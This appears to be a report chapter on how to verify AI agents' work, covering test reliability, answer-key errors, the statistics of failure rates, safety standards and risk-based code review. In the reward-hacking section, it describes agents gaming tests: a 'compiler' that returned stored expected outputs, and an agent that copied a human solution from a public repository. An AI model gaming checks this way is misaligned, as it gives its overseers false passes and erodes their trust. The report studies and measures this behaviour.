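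How easily a task can be checked also affects how well AI systems do it. Wei starts from the observation that some tasks are much harder to do than to check, which he calls the asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku takes a while, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it.

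Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

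He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. Karpathy's criterion is whether a system can practise the task, which requires an environment it can reset, a way to make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic way to reward each one.

Wei supports his law by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of those are easy to verify. He also says that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks therefore partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to measure. The wider claim that checking is usually easier than doing is also disputed. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes disagreement over it as the main difference between its author's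 views and those of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

Results from physics fit a gap between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Yet by October 2026, agents working on their own had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. They judged agents poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier related problem when stuck, but they based this on experience and conversations, not measurement.

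In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the kind of agent system that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures to several open problems in theoretical physics. It did not fully solve any of them.

A firm should therefore be careful about inferring an agent's error rate on open-ended work from its record on work that is easy to check. In Job 3 (invented), someone could look up all 60 claims in the market report and find 58 of them true without learning much about whether the report covers the competitors that matter.

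A test can also be good enough to train a model on but not good enough to rely on in use. Mistakes in training do no harm because the environment can be reset. That isn't possible with a payment service, where the same test may let through errors that a business can't accept.

### The oracle problem in software

The hard part of testing software is often knowing what the right result is, as with the leap-year function. Testers call this the oracle problem and have four main ways to deal with it. Job 2, an invented example, can illustrate them.

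The most direct way to check an outcome is against a written specification. If the specification sets the fee on a payment at 2%, a tester can compute the right fee for any amount. Without a specification, testers can look for obvious failures such as crashes, which are wrong whatever the program was supposed to do. They can also compare the program with something else, such as its previous version, though that flags intended changes along with unintended ones. Or they can check a relationship that must hold between results. For example, charging a card and then refunding the full amount should leave the customer's balance where it started, and a tester can check this without knowing the right balance. As a last resort, a person can look at the output and judge it.

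Each method checks part of what the firm cares about. If the specification has the wrong fee, the service won't crash and the refund test will pass, so only a person who knows the contract will notice.

People who write a test may also fail to confirm that it can detect the fault. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote for slow software and that maintainers accepted into their projects. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the code before the fix, so they provided no evidence that the fix had worked. Of 30 accepted fixes, 18 delivered the promised speed-up, while nine showed no significant gain or made things worse.

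The remedy is to run the test on the broken code first. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team does this when it builds coding tasks for training, keeping a test suite only if it fails on the original code and passes on the corrected code. Even then, the tests may not match the instructions. The team found some that checked something other than the task described, and others that required solutions to repeat a typo from the original code.

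Tests can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI warns that tests copied from a past change to a project may reject other solutions that are just as good.

The Qwen Team describes every check as a stand-in for what the user wants, and judges checks by whether they are practical to use at scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and how hard they are for a system to game. Unit tests, which each exercise one small piece of a program, are practical at scale and fairly hard to game but capture little of the intention. AI judges capture more but are easier to game. Expert reviewers capture the intention well and are hard to game, but there are too few of them. The team argues that no existing check does well on all three criteria.

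### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice measured how much tests miss of what a user wants. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR then ran the original programmers' tests, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points.

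METR's researchers also read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed. None of the 15 was ready to merge. One of the four that passed had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the tasks. These estimates are rough, and METR's staff made them without the original programmers.

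In the second study (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests. 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change.

They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A maintainer's verdict is therefore an unreliable check too. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' work was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others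 for failing to fix the problem or for breaking something else.

The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore says its results do not show the limit of what the agents can do. The results are also dated, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended moving to another benchmark because SWE-bench Verified had become contaminated. Current agents may well do better on both measures.

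How much the gap matters depends on what the firm needs. For a script that someone will run once and delete, passing the tests may be enough. Engineers will have to read and modify the payment service in Job 2 (invented) for years, so code that works but is hard to understand causes problems that the tests can't detect.

Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't guarantee quality either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes after projects had merged them. Their odds of later needing a verified fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. Little at the time of merging distinguished the changes that would need fixing, and the clearest sign was the number of separate edits a change had already gone through.

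### Passing the test without doing the job

The more an agent works towards a test, the less a pass may mean. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. In METR's 2025 study, for example, the agent sometimes looked up the human programmer's solution in the project's public code repository, and METR had to exclude those runs.

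Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured in *SpecBench* how much passing visible tests overstates the quality of the work. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser for a data format to an entire operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification and visible tests that the agents could run as often as they liked. Hidden tests, which the agents never saw, checked the same features in combinations that the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering them separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

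Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Runs with Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines. On tasks with over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, since some small tasks have tricky interactions and some large ones divide neatly into parts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but extra attempts did not reliably close them.

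The most blatant case was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test programs in a stored table and returned the expected results instead of compiling anything. More often, the agent had built each feature separately, so the features worked individually but failed when combined.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming, because honest programmers also overlook cases. That study counted a solution as gaming only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Either kind of failure gives the person receiving the work a false pass, but the remedies differ. More varied tests will expose honest oversights, whereas an agent that games its tests may also game the new ones if it can see them.

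Researchers can tell the two apart by planting a test that no honest solution can pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, told them not to tamper with or bypass the tests, and invited them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent solves the problem and fails the faulty test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent writes code that gives the wrong answer the test expects. The engineers in Job 2 (invented) could occasionally plant such a test and see what their agent does.

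Clear instructions also seem to help. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that three commercial coding agents gamed tests far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine of its 154 problems were ambiguous.

Even a fair set of hidden tests covers only some of the cases a program may have to handle. A later section discusses the number of passes needed to support a claim of high reliability.

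### When the answer key is wrong

An outcome check can also mark correct work as wrong. Chandra and colleagues graded their 50 physics problems by comparing each agent's final number with an expert's, which doesn't show whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning. GPT-6 Astra ultimately missed one problem, but at first it appeared to have missed several more. When the experts rechecked those, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers all matched the corrected ones.

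Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists audited six widely used benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 from the grading, and only 19 from the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, an equal quantity. Another question asked for an energy without specifying the units of spin, and the two usual conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. After corrections that included removing 86 of the 202 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%.

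Errors in the answer key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions (an invented figure), and no wrong answer matches a wrong key. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| System's true accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 98% | 20 | 49 | 29% |

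When an answer is rejected, the weaker system has nearly always made a mistake, but with the stronger system the more likely cause is an error in the answer key. Someone who sends every rejected answer back to a strong system will mostly be asking it to replace right answers with wrong ones.

Reviewers who look only at rejected answers will miss a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. Such a match can easily happen when the person who wrote the key and the AI system share a misconception, as the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Rechecking a small random sample of accepted answers is one way to find these cases.

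The reconciliation in Job 1 (invented) checks the migration against the old accounting system, which may itself contain mistakes. Suppose the old system lists the same $4,000 supplier invoice twice, and the agent notices and moves only one copy. The totals will differ by $4,000, so a correct migration will fail the reconciliation. A clerk who assumes the old total is right will have the agent put the duplicate back, and the firm will pay the supplier twice.

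## High-risk work: what passing tests proves, and what standards require beyond it

An outcome check can mislead because the test or the answer key is wrong. Even if both are right, how much passing every test proves about an agent's work depends on the number of tests. A few hundred are enough to rule out an error rate of one in a hundred. No feasible number can rule out the tiny failure rates that matter in aircraft, so aviation and industrial standards also require evidence about how people built the software.

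### The rule of three

If outputs are independent and each has probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* in a row are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a 1% error rate gets 300 in a row right with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and an agent with a higher error rate does so less often. So 300 trials without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is under about 1%.

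The general rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. After *n* trials without an error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, hence the name "rule of three". For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The result is an upper limit on the error rate. An agent with 300 clean trials may have an error rate far below 1%, but showing that takes more trials.

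In Job 2, an invented example, a review that catches 60% of faults pays for itself only if more than 1.67% of changes are faulty. After about 180 changes without a fault, the firm could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.67% and stop reviewing. The agent's actual fault rate is 2%, so it has only a 2.6% chance of getting through 180 changes without a fault. The firm would also have to wait before counting a change as clean, because faults take 30 days on average to surface.

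The rule assumes that the tester notices every error. If a check catches only a share *d* of errors, *n* clean trials show only that the error rate is below about 3/(*nd*). With a 60% detection rate, 300 clean trials show that the rate is below about 1.7%.

A failure during the test raises a different problem. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design allowed one failure per 1,000 emergencies, a modest target because a simpler system without software served as a backup. The utility could simulate realistic emergencies, and 4,603 runs without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software met the target.

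A team that can fix the software after each failure and repeat the same test without limit will eventually pass it, whatever the true failure rate. Littlewood and Wright therefore require more runs when there have been earlier failures. They calculate that the total needed rises from 4,602 runs with no failures to 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. Software that fails on run 1,000 must then pass another 5,635 runs. This second test is shorter than the original 4,602 runs only if the failure came after run 2,033.

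A firm that adjusts an agent's prompt and reruns the same 300 cases until they all pass has even weaker evidence, because it has ignored the earlier failures and fitted the prompt to those cases.

### From trials to hours

For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Showing at 99% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore takes 4.6/λ hours of testing without a failure.

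| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 4,600 | 190 days |
| One in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 53 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 46 million | 5,200 years |
| One in a billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

The test has to start again after any change to the software, unless someone can show that the change does not affect reliability (Thomas, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). A firm that replaced the model behind its agent every few months would never finish even the 190-day test.

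*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the last row as the limit on catastrophic failure conditions in civil aircraft. This limit is not excessively strict, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten the test for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of a system that just meets this target would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average time to the first failure to 114 years, but they note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten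 copies.

Engineers can also record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs that Butler and Finelli analysed, finding the last bug needed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

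Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Running several versions and taking a vote would help if the versions failed independently, but in Knight and Leveson's experiment they did not. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence at these failure rates. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as independence predicts, yet a century of testing would probably show none.

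According to Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb, software that has run for *t* hours without failing has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours, if the tester started with no opinion about its reliability. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 100 is about 9%, and in the next 1,000 it is 50%.

A tester who already has good reason to trust the software can conclude more, but that conclusion rests mostly on the prior evidence. To expect a million hours of failure-free operation after testing for 1,000 hours, the tester essentially has to expect a million before testing begins. A developer's record rarely justifies that expectation. If a team's method has succeeded on all of its last *n* projects, and nothing was known about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten successes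 out of ten.

### Tests have to resemble real use

These figures apply only to the kind of input that the tests contained. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, discuss a client who wants to use an existing operating system in safety equipment and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. That is more than enough hours, but they count only if the new equipment will give the system the same mix of inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show that.

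They insist on exactly the same mix of inputs because a single unusual input can matter. Some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. Logs of ordinary operation are unlikely to include that combination, so software with a clean record will fail in a new installation where the combination occasionally occurs. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

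Job 1, an invented example, has the same problem. Suppose the agent has migrated 300 dollar invoices without a mistake. The rule of three then gives an error rate under 1% for dollar invoices, but it gives no bound for invoices in euros. If all 300 came from one supplier in one format, they are also closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones.

Ladkin and Littlewood's other conditions are also hard to meet with AI agents. The tester has to detect every failure, and one run must not affect the next. An agent breaks the second condition if it keeps notes between tasks or works in files that its earlier runs have changed.

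### When it is possible to test everything

If a program accepts few enough inputs, a tester can try them all. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) describes a system that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. His example program takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, so it has 2^27, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At that speed, a 32-core computer can run about 880 million tests a day, enough to cover every input.

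The oracle, an executable version of the program's formal specification, took up most of the time in Ashmore's tests. Without it, each core could run the software about a million times a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers allow far more testing than in 1993, so the doubt is now about whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

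Butler and Finelli allow one more exception, for software that acts rarely but runs quickly. If an emergency system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their extreme target takes 16 days instead of a million years.

Exhaustive testing is impossible for a language model, because there are far too many possible prompts, but it is possible for some of the code that a model writes. Suppose a function in Job 2 (invented) calculates the fee on payments of up to $10,000 for four types of card. With amounts in cents, there are four million inputs, and Ashmore's 32-core system could check them all against the fee schedule in under seven minutes. The check would be conclusive for that function if the schedule is right and the function uses only the amount and the card type.

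### What a clean sample shows about a document

The rule of three concerns a process that produces many outputs. Someone who receives a single report instead needs to know whether that report is reliable after some of its claims have checked out. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) answers this question with a quantity called the predictive value of a pass.

Suppose a report has *n* claims and an unreliable one contains *f* false claims. A reader picks *b* claims at random and accepts the report if all of them are true. An unreliable report passes with probability

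*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If the reader thought beforehand that the report was reliable with probability *r*, then Bayes' rule gives

chance that a report that passed is reliable = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*).

Job 3, an invented example, has 60 claims, two of them false. The probability that a check of 15 claims misses both is (45 × 44)/(60 × 59), or 56%. The table assumes that the firm starts with even odds that a report has no false claims, and that an unreliable report has two.

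| Claims checked | Chance of missing both false claims | Chance that a report that passed is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 15 | 56% | 64% |
| 30 | 25% | 80% |
| 40 | 11% | 90% |
| 46 | 5% | 95% |
| 54 | 1% | 99% |

Fifteen clean lookups are strong evidence that the report has fewer than ten false claims, because with ten or more, the sample would have caught at least one of them over 95% of the time. A sample this size can therefore expose a report with errors throughout, but it is unlikely to catch the few errors in one that is nearly all true.

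A clean check also proves less when the agent's reports often contain false claims. If only one in five reports had no false claims, 15 clean lookups would raise the firm's confidence that a report is error-free from 20% to just 31%. A careless reader who recognises only 60% of the false claims they check would miss both errors 72% of the time when checking 15 claims.

The firm can then work out how many claims to check. If it gains *V* by accepting a reliable report and loses *L* by accepting an unreliable one, it should accept a report only when the chance that the report is reliable is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *V*, the threshold is 90%, and the firm needs 40 lookups.

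Adding true claims to an unreliable report makes it more likely to pass if the reader checks the same number of claims. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that when a report contains two false claims and the reader checks five of its claims, it passes 22% of the time if it has ten claims and about 88% of the time if it has 80. For a pass to be 80% reliable, the reader has to check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80.

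Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations, and the results closely matched the formula. This is weak support, because they built the "reports" from claims that other researchers had already labelled true or false, and sampled them at random. Errors in real AI reports may cluster in one topic, and some claims matter more than others. A reader who knows which claims the decision depends on, or which ones the agent is likely to get wrong, can do better than random sampling by checking those first.

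### How standards scale evidence with consequence

Engineers who can't prove a failure rate by testing still have to decide how much evidence is enough. In aviation, they use DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept as a basis for approving aircraft software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, such as "the code complies with the detailed requirements", and someone other than the author has to confirm some of them.

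| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No coverage target |

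At Level D, developers have to plan the work, write down what the software should do and test it against that. The biggest step comes at Level C, where they also write detailed requirements for each part of the program, review the code against them and test each part. Level B mostly adds independent checks. At Level A, developers need more of these checks and the strictest test coverage, and they must examine any machine code that does not correspond to the program as written.

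To illustrate the coverage column, suppose the payment service in Job 2 (invented) should send money only if a manager has approved the payment and the account has enough funds, but the agent wrote "or" instead of "and". A test with both conditions true runs every statement and passes. Adding a test with both false covers both outcomes of the decision, and that test passes too. Level A coverage also requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself. One of these, a payment with approval but not enough funds, exposes the fault because the payment goes through when it should not.

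Most of these objectives concern how people did the work, and none specifies a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that methods for predicting reliability from development data did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected to the same position in an earlier version of the standard. They wrote that regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot get proof of it, and so accept other evidence that is insufficient.

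IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, does set a maximum rate of dangerous failures for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). One set of limits applies to equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system, and another to equipment that works continuously. The table gives Ladkin and Littlewood's calculations of how much failure-free testing it would take to show, with 99% confidence, that equipment meets each limit.

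| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 460 | 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 460 million |

The standard recommends methods, and more of them at each higher level, but does not require developers to show that their software meets these limits. The 2010 edition highly recommends tests that call every function at SIL 1, run every statement at SIL 2, take every branch at SIL 3, and exercise every condition at SIL 4. It also highly recommends mathematically precise specifications at SIL 4. A developer who skips a highly recommended method has to justify the decision to an assessor. At SIL 1 the assessor can be a colleague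 who did not work on the system, but at SIL 4 it has to be a separate organisation.

Ladkin and Littlewood consider this odd, because the equipment can meet the numerical limit only if the software does. They know of very few cases where anyone has shown that the software meets it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the recommended methods make failures less likely, and no agreement on what failure rate a developer can claim after following them. The methods are a reasonable way to find and prevent faults, but nobody has measured how well they work.

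Engineers can also design the system so that it does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safeguard. In Job 2, the safeguard could be a fixed ceiling on payments that no AI-written code can change.

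Suppose the firm wants at most one wrong large payment in 100,000. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing the service as a whole would take 300,000 trials without a failure. If the AI-written code lets through one in 1,000 and the ceiling stops all but one in 100 of those, the combination meets the target. Showing the two rates separately takes 3,000 trials without a failure for the code and 300 for the ceiling. This works only if the ceiling's failures are independent of the code's, so the ceiling should be simple and a different team should maintain it.

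Analysts who assume that software never fails also put effort in the wrong place. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if a mechanical part fails or if both the software and its backup fail. The mechanical part has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, and the backup has a one in 100 chance. An analyst who treats the software as practically perfect will try to improve the mechanical part. But if the software actually fails one time in 100, it and its backup fail together one time in 10,000, ten times as often as the mechanical part.

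The US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar idea to software that medical-device makers use in their factories and quality systems. Under its guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, a manufacturer first asks whether a software failure could foreseeably compromise the safety of the devices. If so, the guidance calls for more rigorous testing, such as scripted tests with expected results written in advance. Otherwise, a tester can explore the software without a script and keep a short record.

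The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs bases risk on the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence, meaning how much the decision rests on the model instead of other evidence. In one of its examples, a model alone determines which patients need monitoring in hospital after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but the manufacturer also tests samples before release. The first model needs much stronger evidence because no other check would catch its mistakes.

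### Matching code review to predicted risk

Some companies now apply this principle to individual code changes. Under the break-even rule, a firm gains by sorting changes into groups with different fault rates. In Job 2 (invented), suppose half of the 200 monthly changes are low-risk, with a 0.5% fault rate, and half are high-risk, with a 3.5% rate. The changes still produce four faults a month.

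| Policy | Low-risk changes | High-risk changes | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review all 200 | −$3,500 | +$5,500 | +$2,000 |
| Review only the high-risk changes | $0 | +$5,500 | +$5,500 |

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a scheme of this kind on a very large scale. Changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the increase, and reviewers were falling behind. Meta built a system called RADAR that approves some changes without a human reviewer. Most AI-written changes go through these stages:

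- **Exclusions.** RADAR rejects changes to open-source code and to code under financial-reporting controls. An AI prompt that generates changes in bulk also needs a clean record, with no production incidents in the past 60 days.
- **A risk score.** A model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Prompts with an established record can use the route for the safest 50% of changes, and others for the safest 20%.
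- **An AI review.** A language model reads the code, and approves it only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. If it passes every stage, people still have some time to reject it before it takes effect. Changes written by people face a stricter default, and only the safest 5% qualify.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR accepts only changes that a model has already scored as unlikely to cause trouble. These would probably have caused fewer incidents than other changes with any reviewer or none, so the figures don't show that automated review is as good as human review. The reported reduction of "over 330%"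 in the time to close a change can't be literally true, because no time can fall by more than 100%.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* gives a more useful comparison, though the company is describing its own product. Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a language model to label each change as high or low risk. Changes to login, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high risk, and changes to styling, tests and documentation are low risk. A person reviews any change that touches 100 or more files or protected parts of the code, regardless of the model's label.

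During the trial, 671 low-risk changes went in without review, and engineers reversed none of them. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.45% on the reversal rate, and Vercel's slightly more cautious formula gives 0.6%. Another 513 low-risk changes were reviewed because their authors or colleagues wanted a review, and engineers reversed two. Two reversals are too few to show a difference between the groups, because if review had no effect, both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

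The comparison was not randomized, and reversals are an imperfect measure of faults because engineers don't reverse a change whose fault they haven't noticed. The model also labelled 8% of security changes as low risk. Only one incident during the trial forced engineers to withdraw a release. The model had labelled the change involved as high risk, and a human reviewer had approved it.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Meta on the riskiest 5% of code changes over five weeks, 15,794 in all. For a randomly chosen half, Meta's system assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience and warned code authors who tried to proceed without that reviewer's approval. They could dismiss the warning if they gave a reason.

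Authors in that group abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more of their changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Their changes took only 0.45% longer to merge. But the study measured risk by the risk model's own score, not by the number of incidents, so authors who learn what the model penalises could lower the score without making the code safer.

A firm can test its own low-risk group with the rule of three. In Job 2, the group gets 100 changes a month. To show at 95% confidence that the group's fault rate is below the 1.67% break-even rate, the firm needs 180 changes without a fault, which takes about two months plus the time for faults to surface. To show a rate below 0.5%, it needs 600, or six months' work. A new agent should start with full review and move to lighter review only once its record supports the change.

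### What raises a job's level

DO-178C classifies software by the worst harm its failure could cause. The other schemes also take into account whether anything else would catch the error and whether the agent has a record on similar work. For office work, reversibility and feedback delay also matter. The table applies these criteria to the three invented jobs. None endangers life, so "high" means high for a business.

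| | Job 1: migration | Job 2: code changes | Job 3: market report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | Payments to the wrong suppliers | Wrong charges to many customers | Leases and hiring based on false claims |
| Other safeguards | Old system, for comparison | Tests, where they cover the change | None |
| Undoing an error | Easy before the first payment | Easy for code, hard for money | Easy now, hard in 18 months |
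| Time until an error shows | Minutes, if it changes a total | 30 days on average | 18 months or never |
| Level | Low, then medium once payments start | Low for help text, high for code that moves money | High |

Job 1 needs a different level of checking once the first payment is made from the new records. Until then, a full comparison with the old system is enough. After that, a person should approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

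The changes in Job 2 don't all have the same risk level, so it helps to sort them. A correction to a help page can go in after automatic checks. A change to the code that sends money needs tests for every condition in its decisions and a reviewer who did not write it, as at Level A of DO-178C.

Job 3 is the riskiest of the three under the FDA's two tests, because the decision is expensive and rests on the report alone. A scheme that sorts work by the systems it can affect would probably treat it as the least dangerous and let it through, since a report can't crash or send money. If the firm also commissioned its own market research, the report would have less influence on the decision, and checking a sample of 15 claims might be enough. Without that research, the firm should look up all 60.

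## What checking the steps adds, and what it costs

Looking up all 60 claims in the Job 3 report (invented) is a step check, and it takes much longer than reading the conclusion. Step checks usually take more work than outcome checks, so they are worth doing only if they find something that a test of the result can't.

### What a test of the result can't find

Testing an answer doesn't show whether it came from sound reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a language model. The model was asked how many face masks a man named Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. The answer is right, which is enough for a reader who only wants the number, but a pupil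 couldn't learn the method from that explanation.

A test also can't show that a method that worked this time will fail next time. Suppose the agent in Job 1 (invented) writes a script that matches payments to suppliers by name. No two suppliers at head office share a name, so even comparing every field finds nothing wrong. If the firm then uses the script for a branch with two suppliers called Smith & Sons, it will merge their accounts. Someone who reads the script can see the problem in advance.

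A failed test often doesn't show where the work went wrong. The clerk in Job 1 may know that the totals differ by $312.40 without knowing which of the 16 steps caused it. If the clerk can trace the first error to step 12 and the agent can restart from there, the agent has a 77% chance of completing the remaining five steps without another error, compared with a 44% chance of redoing all 16 without one.

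### Judging answers or judging steps

Most measurements of step checking come from model training. Outcome supervision trains a model only on whether its final answers are right, while process supervision trains it on judgments or examples of each step.

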